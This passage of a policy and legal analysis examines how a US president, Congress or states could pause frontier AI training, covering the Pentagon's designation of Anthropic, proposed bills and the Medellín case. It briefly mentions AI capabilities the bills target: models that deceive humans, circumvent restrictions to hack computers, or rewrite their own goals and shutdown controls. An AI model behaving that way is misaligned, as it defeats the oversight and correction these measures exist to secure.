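Two other laws let the government exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. Lawfare explains that one can cover purchases by any federal agency, while the other covers only defense contracts. The Pentagon used both to designate Anthropic a security risk in early 2026, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, with different results.

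| | Defense contracts law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Government-wide law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Blocked in March 2026, found unlawful in August | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The Pentagon had reason to see Claude as a security risk |

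In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep it from performing certain military functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it was unsuitable, and that the law required officials to try less intrusive measures first (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

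Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but they have different implications for a president considering a pause. The Washington court was willing to defer to a prediction about what a company might do to its own model, which would help a government that wanted to act before any harm occurred. The San Francisco court examined why officials had acted, and a president who stopped one company's training after a public quarrel would face the same inquiry. A limit on every company above a threshold would be easier to defend.

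Neither designation required Anthropic to stop training. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

### Criminal law

A president cannot create a crime by executive order. The Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal courts may punish only what Congress has made criminal, and no federal statute makes it a crime to train a large model. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize existing laws against identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer. Those laws would cover a company that instructed its model to attack another company's systems, but not a training run in which nobody broke into anything.

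Criminal law could still back up the other tools, because Congress has made it a crime to disobey many orders issued under them. Willful violations of export controls or of the emergency powers act can bring up to 20 years in prison. That threat helps explain why Anthropic shut down its models within hours, even though it thought the government was wrong. But prosecutors would have to show that the order was valid, which depends on the statute behind it.

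### The constitutional claims

A company could accept that a statute covers its training and still argue that the Constitution forbids the order. Its most likely arguments would concern free speech, property rights and the limits on how much power Congress can delegate to the president.

**Free speech.** Courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code. In the 1990s, federal judges struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. An AI company might also argue that training involves editorial choices, since the company decides what a model will and will not say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic choices count as expression, though several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

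The government's best reply is that a limit on computation applies regardless of what a model produces, so it would cover a chatbot and a weather model equally. The government could also argue that model weights are purely functional, because they run on a computer and no human can read them. These arguments are strong for a cap on training, weaker for a ban on releasing weights, and weakest for a ban on publishing research, because the purpose of that ban is to stop people from learning something.

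Companies seeking compensation under the Fifth Amendment would argue that they borrowed billions of dollars to build data centers that are worth far less if they can't be used as intended. Courts usually judge such claims by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of action the government took.

The government has an unusually close precedent on compensation. The owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 also demanded it. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines and had closed them under the pressure of war. AI companies could respond that the country is not at war. They would also have a better claim if the government seized their chips than if it only restricted what the chips could do.

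**Delegation.** Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to the president without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A company could argue that letting a president do whatever seems "necessary or appropriate" for national defense gives no guidance. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a fund that pays for rural telephone and internet service. The government would add that Congress has traditionally delegated more freely in defense and foreign affairs, and it would probably win. The company has a better chance of persuading judges who dislike a broad delegation to read the statute narrowly to avoid the constitutional question.

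### Stopping training for weeks or for years

A president who is wrong about the law can still stop a company for a while. The company must decide whether to obey before any judge has ruled, and defiance could expose its executives to prosecution. Its customers, lenders and cloud providers may also act before a ruling. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth only had to make his Defense Production Act threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not win a case over it. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that on the day the Commerce Department relaxed its ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI was already letting the administration screen the first users of its own new model. OpenAI had received no public order to do so.

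How long an order lasts depends heavily on what stands behind it.

| Order | Authority | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of gold mines, 1942 | Wartime statutes | Almost three years | The government lifted it near the end of the war |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | No statute | About eight weeks | The Supreme Court |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs, 2025 | Emergency powers act, wrongly interpreted | More than ten months | The Supreme Court |
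| Ban on Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Export law, never tested in court | Less than three weeks | An arrangement with the company |

The tariffs are the most useful comparison for a president who wants to act quickly. Lower courts ruled against them in 2025 but suspended their own rulings while the government appealed, so importers kept paying. Judges might do the same with a ruling against an order to stop training if the government described a serious danger to the public. But they might instead block the order during the appeal, because the government can refund a tariff but cannot restore ten months that a company has lost to its competitors.

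Each extra month would weaken the legal case for a pause. The export provision that the Commerce Department cited in June authorizes only interim controls. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensating property owners, but added that a freeze of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Companies would also have more time to find a favorable court and a suitable plaintiff.

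The order would be just as easy to withdraw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the June controls in an announcement he posted on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Even the president who imposed a halt to training could end it the same way, perhaps in exchange for something unrelated to AI, and China might get no warning.

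The most defensible use of these powers would be to pause the largest training runs for a few months while Congress wrote a statute. The president would need to apply the same limit to every company and give public reasons for it. If Congress then voted the statute down, a president who kept the order in place would be in much the same position as Truman in 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down his seizure of the steel mills.

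## Bills in Congress to pause or ban advanced AI

A president who halted large training runs by order would soon need a statute to keep the halt going. Members of Congress began proposing such statutes in 2026. Their efforts intensified in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared the companies' products posed existential risks. Within a week, Republicans and Democrats had started several joint efforts to regulate AI (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Only a few of the year's proposals would pause or ban any AI development.

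| Proposal | Main effect | What would end the halt | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders) | No new data centers | A further act of Congress | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | For the pause, a working department with rules in place | Introduced September 23, 2026 |
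| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban on self-improving models | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval | Announced in summary, September 28, 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Federal testing program | No halt | In the Senate Commerce Committee since 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| "Duty of care" | Companies must show they take reasonable precautions | No halt | Senate talks, September 2026 |

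None of these had become law by early December 2026. The bills that members have introduced will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

A foreign government that paused its own companies' AI development in return for an American pause would care who could end the American one. Senator Bernie Sanders's first bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let data center construction resume only after Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. His second bill would give the executive branch more say over when the pause ends.

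### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The second definition closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft halt agreement.

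The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's cap. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

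This arrangement would give the president considerable control over how long the pause lasted. The president nominates the head of a department and oversees its hiring and rules. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving loose rules, or prolong it for years by leaving enough of them empty. The pause's length would not formally depend on China's conduct.

A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, describes the board's role as advisory, so the secretary could presumably overrule it. Eisenhower's scientists had no formal power either, but they worked in the White House and could make their case to him directly.

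The penalties are much heavier than those in the Defense Production Act. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the government forces a company to dissolve.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and would require the new department to work with the State Department on them. But Congress does not approve an agreement by calling for one to be negotiated, and presidents have long treated such instructions as advice because they regard negotiation as their own power. If the sponsors wanted the law to support a binding agreement, they could expressly authorize the president to conclude one and specify the minimum terms. The president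 could then bring a pause into force without another vote in Congress.

### Would the bill ban AI already in use?

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, argued that it would. His main evidence is a separate part of the bill that lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any one of them.

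The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

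Schlangen's objection rests on a sound reading of the precursor list. It may even understate the problem, because the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, and quite small models can bluff in a game. Prosecutors would presumably ignore such models, but companies would have to rely on that restraint, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The objection is weaker against the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors appear to have narrowed. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. They announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI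 that roughly equals human reasoning. Under the early wording, Astra might have been illegal on release. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance. A court would still have to decide whether that means the performance of an ordinary adult, whom current models already beat at many tasks, or of the best specialist in each field.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Neither disputed in his answer that the bill covers today's leading models, and the sponsors see what those models can already do as the reason to act.

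That position is consistent, but a ban on possession would require companies to delete or alter some of the systems their customers rely on, whereas a cap on training would leave existing models in use. The ban would also be harder to match abroad, since China would have to agree on how to test for each trait as well as how to count operations. Congress could fix much of this by treating the traits as reasons for the department to examine a model rather than as crimes. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary already describes one trait, a system's ability to modify itself, as a warning sign.

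Some people who worry about advanced AI object to other parts of the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban that the United States would impose alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Several employees of AI companies, however, endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

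### Banning AI that improves itself

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, meaning they design and build better versions of themselves. It would also ban models that, on their own, rewrite their basic goals or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until the government had adopted safeguards and an agency had approved the activity.

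According to the rest of the summary, as described in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), the agency would license training as well as deployment, regulate advanced chips, and receive reports from independent auditors stationed inside every frontier company. Criminal penalties would apply to employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches and to those who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. The bill calls for the administration to pursue enforceable agreements with other countries. Khanna consulted MIRI, METR and other nonprofits rather than AI executives.

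Licenses, resident auditors and chip rules are much of what the United States would need at home to carry out an international pause. If Congress put them into law first, a president could offer China access to an inspection system that already existed. American negotiators would also know which kinds of monitoring the companies could tolerate.

Casar has moved in the same direction. In November he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement an important priority for the new Congress, and thought it might attract Republicans. When asked how it would work, he pointed to his larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once without defining it. The term would be hard to define because engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model, and no obvious line separates a very productive tool from a model that improves itself. Khanna's focus on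 changes that models make on their own suggests that one answer is to require a person to approve each important change.

Such a rule would be hard to verify abroad. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation a cluster has performed, but to find out whether a person or a model designed an improvement, they would need to read a company's research logs, which companies and governments guard closely. So the proposal that Casar thinks Republicans might accept is also one of the hardest to turn into an agreement with China, unless Congress pairs it with a compute threshold.

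### Testing and a duty of care

The bill with the clearest support from both parties would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, without pausing their development. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), backed by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the secretary of energy set up the program. The Department of Energy also oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with secret technical work and with judging dangers that nobody can fully test. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that evaluations led by industry "are not enough" and citing incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked public websites.

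Senate negotiators were discussing a looser rule at the same time. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, requiring them to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm, and the commerce secretary could ask for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty would have little force if the secretary never asked.

Both ideas could still help a later pause. A president cannot promise China a limit based on models' capabilities unless someone in the government can measure them. Test results might also persuade senators who doubt the danger, much as the weapons laboratories' assessments have shaped votes on nuclear testing. But cautious scientists may decline to give senators the certainty they ask for, as happened in 1999.

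### The letters before the Xi visit

Democrats also tried to influence the talks that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China planned to hold in Washington on September 24. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on September 18. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their aims: shared standards and red lines, a standing channel for emergencies, limits on the spread of advanced AI to others, and contact between the two countries' researchers. A president could do most of that through a political commitment. Casar signed the letter, although his own bill would go much further.

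Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump on September 23. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, describes a request for a "formal agreement" with China on guardrails and standards, including technical ways to verify it. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. Both accounts describe the same letter, since they give the same date and number of signatories, name Maria Cantwell among them, and quote the same sentence about AI being "too powerful" for the two countries to avoid such talks.

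The senators asked for an agreement and raised a pause as one possibility, so the letter is not evidence that 17 senators would vote for a halt. Unlike the Republican senators who wrote to Iran in 2015, they encouraged a president of the other party to make a deal. But Democrats did not agree on everything about China. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was then pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chip-making equipment.

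### The votes in the next Congress

The Congress that begins in January 2027 will sit until January 2029, when Trump's term also ends, so he will be able to veto nearly everything it passes. In September he said the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity was a hoax. The table shows how many votes each step would need if every member voted.

| Step | Senate | House | Enough to block it |
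|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a pause treaty | 67 | None | 34 senators, or the president |
| Pass a pause law the president supports | 60 to end debate | 218 | 41 senators, or half of the House |
| Pass a pause law over a veto | 67 | 290 | 34 senators, or 146 representatives |
| Repeal the law with the president's support | 60 to end debate | 218 | 41 senators, or half of the House |
| Repeal the law over a veto | 67 | 290 | 34 senators, or 146 representatives |

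The midterm elections of November 2026 are more likely to change which party needs votes from the other side than to remove the need for them. The 2024 elections left Republicans with 53 Senate seats and Democrats and their allies with 47. If all 47 voted together, they would need 13 Republicans to end a filibuster and 20 to approve a treaty. Even a net gain of six seats, which would reverse the two parties' positions, would leave Democrats 7 votes short of 60 and 14 short of 67. Unanimous Democratic support also seems unlikely, since only 17 of them signed a letter that merely mentioned a pause.

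Control of the House makes a larger difference, because a majority there can pass a bill without votes from the minority. The speaker largely decides which bills reach the floor. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, signaled that the House would not act on AI before the elections and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". 218 members can force a vote by signing a petition, but members of the speaker's party rarely want to defy their leader in public.

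With the president opposed, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, which is more than a treaty requires. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, on the annual defense bill in January 2021. That suggests the defense bill is a better route than a separate AI bill. Congress passed the 1992 halt to nuclear testing and the limits on leaving NATO as parts of larger bills. A compute threshold in the defense bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, but Trump would have to veto the year's military policy to stop it. Some Republicans might ask for a federal override of state AI laws in return.

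If Trump wanted a pause, many Republican senators would probably follow him, and at least 17 Democrats had already urged him to make a deal. By the reasoning of Kreps and colleagues, he would have to concede less for the remaining votes than almost anyone else, because he has spent years describing AI as a race that America must win. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could not count on the same advantage.

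### What a law would add, and how Congress could undo it

A law restricting AI training would let prosecutors and inspectors act against American companies, which an international agreement usually cannot do by itself. It would also give China better evidence of American intentions than a president's signature. Since early 2010, neither party has held the 60 Senate seats needed to end a filibuster, so a law that survives one nearly always has votes from both parties. Some of its supporters in Congress are likely to remain in office after the president leaves.

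Once Congress had passed the law, 41 senators could use the filibuster to block its repeal, just as 41 could have blocked its passage. If the president also supported the pause, 34 senators would be enough to sustain a veto of a repeal bill. A foreign government could count the pause's supporters in the Senate after each election to judge roughly how secure the American commitment was.

The warning would be rough because no Congress can bind the next one, which has the same power to make and repeal laws. If Congress wrote that only a two-thirds vote could end the pause, a later Congress could repeal that requirement along with the rest of the law. The filibuster is even weaker because it is a Senate practice, not part of the Constitution. A majority of senators ended it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, and could do the same for legislation.

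Opponents could weaken the law without repealing it, because the Senate can pass certain budget measures by simple majority. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal President Obama's health care law, but a few months later they passed a tax bill, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate, that cut the penalty for not having insurance to zero. The requirement to buy insurance stayed in the statute. This method probably could not remove prison terms, which have little to do with the budget, but it could remove a tax on excess computation.

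Money for enforcement would be the easiest target. Inspectors need salaries every year, and the House alone can refuse to fund them. Congress could provide several years of funding in advance, but a president can ask it to cancel money already approved, and the Senate can agree by simple majority. In July 2025, 51 senators voted to cancel about $9 billion this way, mostly in foreign aid.

The law would also need to account for what China did. A permanent American ban, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would stay in force even if China kept training, which is partly why Marcus objects to it. Casar has acknowledged that some critics, including people in the AI industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet that concern by making the limit depend on a comparable Chinese limit. But if the president alone judged whether China was complying,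 a president who wanted to resume training could end the pause by announcing a violation. Congress could instead require a public finding by the intelligence agencies and a vote of both houses before the limit lapsed. That would slow the American response to real cheating, and the negotiators would have to decide how many weeks of delay the United States could accept.

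## State governments: the Medellín case and the fight over state AI laws

A federal law capping AI training would override any state law that allowed more, but if a president promised a pause without such a law, states could keep following their own rules. President George W. Bush ran into this problem when he tried to carry out a World Court ruling in Texas.

### A World Court ruling and a Texas death sentence

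In 1993 police in Houston arrested José Ernesto Medellín, an 18-year-old Mexican, for the rape and murder of two teenage girls. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States had ratified in 1969, required them to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. They did not. A Texas court sentenced him to death, and by the time his lawyers raised the violation, state procedural rules barred the claim.

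Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States had accepted that court's authority over such disputes in a separate protocol. On March 31, 2004, the court ruled that the United States had violated the rights of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans, and that they were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered regardless of state procedural rules.

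Bush's lawyers disagreed with the ruling but accepted that it bound the United States. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), Bush declared in a memorandum of February 28, 2005, that the country would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later he withdrew the United States from the protocol so that the World Court could not hear another such case. The highest criminal court in Texas then dismissed Medellín's new petition, reasoning that neither the ruling nor the memorandum was binding federal law. At the Supreme Court, Virginia and 27 other states backed Texas, while Bush's solicitor general argued on Medellín's side.

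Nobody disputed that the United States had an obligation to Mexico to comply, but the justices had to decide whether that obligation was also law in Texas courts. They ruled for Texas by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts first considered the World Court's judgment itself. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions. Roberts read those words as a promise that governments would act later, not an instruction to judges. The Charter's remedy for a country that fails to comply is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts also noted that no one had identified any country that treated the World Court's judgments as binding in its own courts.

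Roberts then asked whether the president could turn the obligation into domestic law, using Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power from the steel seizure case. The government argued that the treaties implicitly gave Bush this power. Roberts concluded that they implicitly denied it, because the Senate had approved treaties that needed legislation to take effect at home. A president who tried to give them that effect on his own was therefore acting against Congress's implied will, where presidential power is weakest. Bush could still seek compliance by other lawful means, such as persuasion.

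Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but urged Texas to comply voluntarily, since a new hearing would burden the state little. Oklahoma's governor had already commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 Mexicans. Texas executed Medellín on August 5, 2008, although the World Court had ordered the United States three weeks earlier to prevent the execution.

Members of Congress had introduced a bill that summer to require the hearings, but it did not pass. In 2011 the Obama administration asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution of Humberto Leal García, another of the 51, while Congress considered a new bill. The justices refused, five to four, because they would not act on a bill that might never pass. Texas executed him the same day.

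*Medellín* left states bound by self-executing treaties and by federal statutes that implement other treaties. Congress could have passed such a statute to overrule Texas, but without one, even a president who wanted to comply with the treaty could not make a state do so. An AI agreement in which governments "undertake" to restrict training would probably leave state law untouched until Congress acted, and the president could not override that law with a memorandum to governors.

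### What states control

A pause would depend on buildings, electricity and people, and state and local governments regulate all of these.

| State power | How a state could hinder a pause | How a state could support one | Federal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use and building permits | Approve new data centers quickly | Refuse or delay permits | Congress can regulate the data centers directly |
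| Electricity and water | Offer cheap supplies | Deny connections or charge more | Federal regulators oversee wholesale power and interstate transmission |
| Liability | Shield AI companies from lawsuits | Make developers pay for harm | Congress can replace state rules with its own |
| Criminal law | Leave enforcement to federal agents | Punish forbidden training | Congress can override a conflicting state crime |
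| State universities | Train models on their own clusters | Decline to do so | A federal cap on every operator would cover them too |

State ownership would not exempt a university from a federal cap. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld a federal privacy law that restricted how states sell drivers' personal information. It reasoned that the law regulated states as owners of databases, alongside private companies, and did not tell them how to govern their citizens. Congress could likewise regulate a state university as an owner of chips.

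### Overriding states without conscripting them

Congress can override state law, but it may not order states to pass laws or force state officials to carry out a federal program. Lawyers call this rule "anti-commandeering". In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a federal law that made local officials run background checks on people buying handguns. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement by five votes to four. One reason for the rule is that members of Congress could otherwise take credit for a program while states paid for it and took the blame.

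In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the rule to a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting. Congress could ban sports betting directly, but it could not order New Jersey's legislature to keep the state's ban.

Congress could therefore make it a federal crime to train a model in Texas using more than 10²⁴ operations, and send federal agents to enforce the ban. A Texas law licensing such training would have no effect. But Congress could not make the Texas legislature pass a matching ban or order state police to guard a closed data center. *Printz* left open whether Congress may require states merely to hand over information. That could matter for a pause, because state utility regulators' records might help inspectors find hidden clusters.

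State judges are an exception, because the Constitution expressly requires them to apply federal law. Bush's memorandum failed because it was not law, not because he addressed it to state courts.

Congress can also offer states federal grants on the condition that they help, within limits. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take all Medicaid funding, which pays for poor people's health care, from states that refused to expand the program.

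Marijuana shows what can happen when states won't help enforce federal law. Federal law has long banned recreational sales, yet about half the states allow them, and there are too few federal agents to police thousands of shops. Large AI clusters would be much easier to police because they are few, expensive and hard to hide. Small clusters would be harder, and without help from local police or utilities, the federal government could need far more inspectors to find all those covered by the draft halt agreement.

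### Two foreign-policy cases and a ban on state treaties

A federal law can override a state law even when Congress has not explicitly said that it does. In June 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying goods and services from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma, which the president could tighten or lift depending on how the Burmese government behaved. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law. The president could not offer Burma full access to the American market if one state kept penalizing companies that did business there.

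*Crosby* would help a president who negotiated an AI pause under a statute that gave him discretion to bargain. If Congress let him exchange limits on chips or training for Chinese concessions, federal law might preempt a state law that interfered with those exchanges. Even a state law stricter than the federal one could be preempted if it took away something he could offer.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further, because no federal statute was involved. California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs claim unpaid money. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would settle such claims. He promised only that the government would use its "best efforts" to win the states' cooperation, not that the agreement would override state law. The Supreme Court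 still ruled for the insurers, five to four, because the disclosure law conflicted with the president's foreign policy.

A president who agreed to an AI pause without Congress would have trouble relying on *Garamendi*. Five years after that decision, the Court said in *Medellín* that its claims-settlement cases cover "a narrow set of circumstances", and a limit on computation would fall well outside them.

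States also have little power to make foreign commitments. The Constitution forbids them to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, though courts do not require consent for every arrangement. The first Trump administration sued California in 2019 for linking its carbon permit market with Quebec's. A federal judge ruled for the state in 2020, partly because either side could leave. A state could probably sign a similar arrangement on AI, but it would be a weak commitment if it included the same freedom to leave that helped make California's deal lawful.

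### The state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models. *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from AEI, a conservative-leaning research institute, describes these laws as covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that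 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The state's public records law does not cover the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced the unit on November 17, 2026.

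The California and New York laws require companies to describe and report what they do, but do not make them stop training. Their threshold is a hundred times higher than the cap in the draft halt agreement.

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about things like loans, jobs and college admissions. It became the federal government's first target even though it did not limit how powerful a model could become.

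### Washington's attempts to override them

In May 2025 the House passed a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which governors and state attorneys general of both parties had opposed, along with many child safety advocates. The vote was as much about children, artists' rights and the authority of states as about frontier models. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but the annual defense bill passed without a preemption provision.

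Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. The text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, complains of "50 discordant" state standards but does not claim to cancel any of them. It directs federal agencies to put pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
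- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and deny the states that have them some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies must consider making grants depend on a state not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law.

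Trump had the same legal problem as Bush in 2005. A president can sue a state, argue with it or withhold money that Congress lets him withhold, but his order does not displace state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each federal step. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The group replied that the agency has no such authority. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had by then repealed the law that the proposal named.

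The court cases have produced delay but no broad ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on April 24. The department claimed that the state violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while permitting discrimination meant to promote diversity. It did not argue that federal law on AI overrode Colorado's.

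Three days later, with the state's agreement, a judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14. The Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* listed no ruling on the merits as of mid-November.

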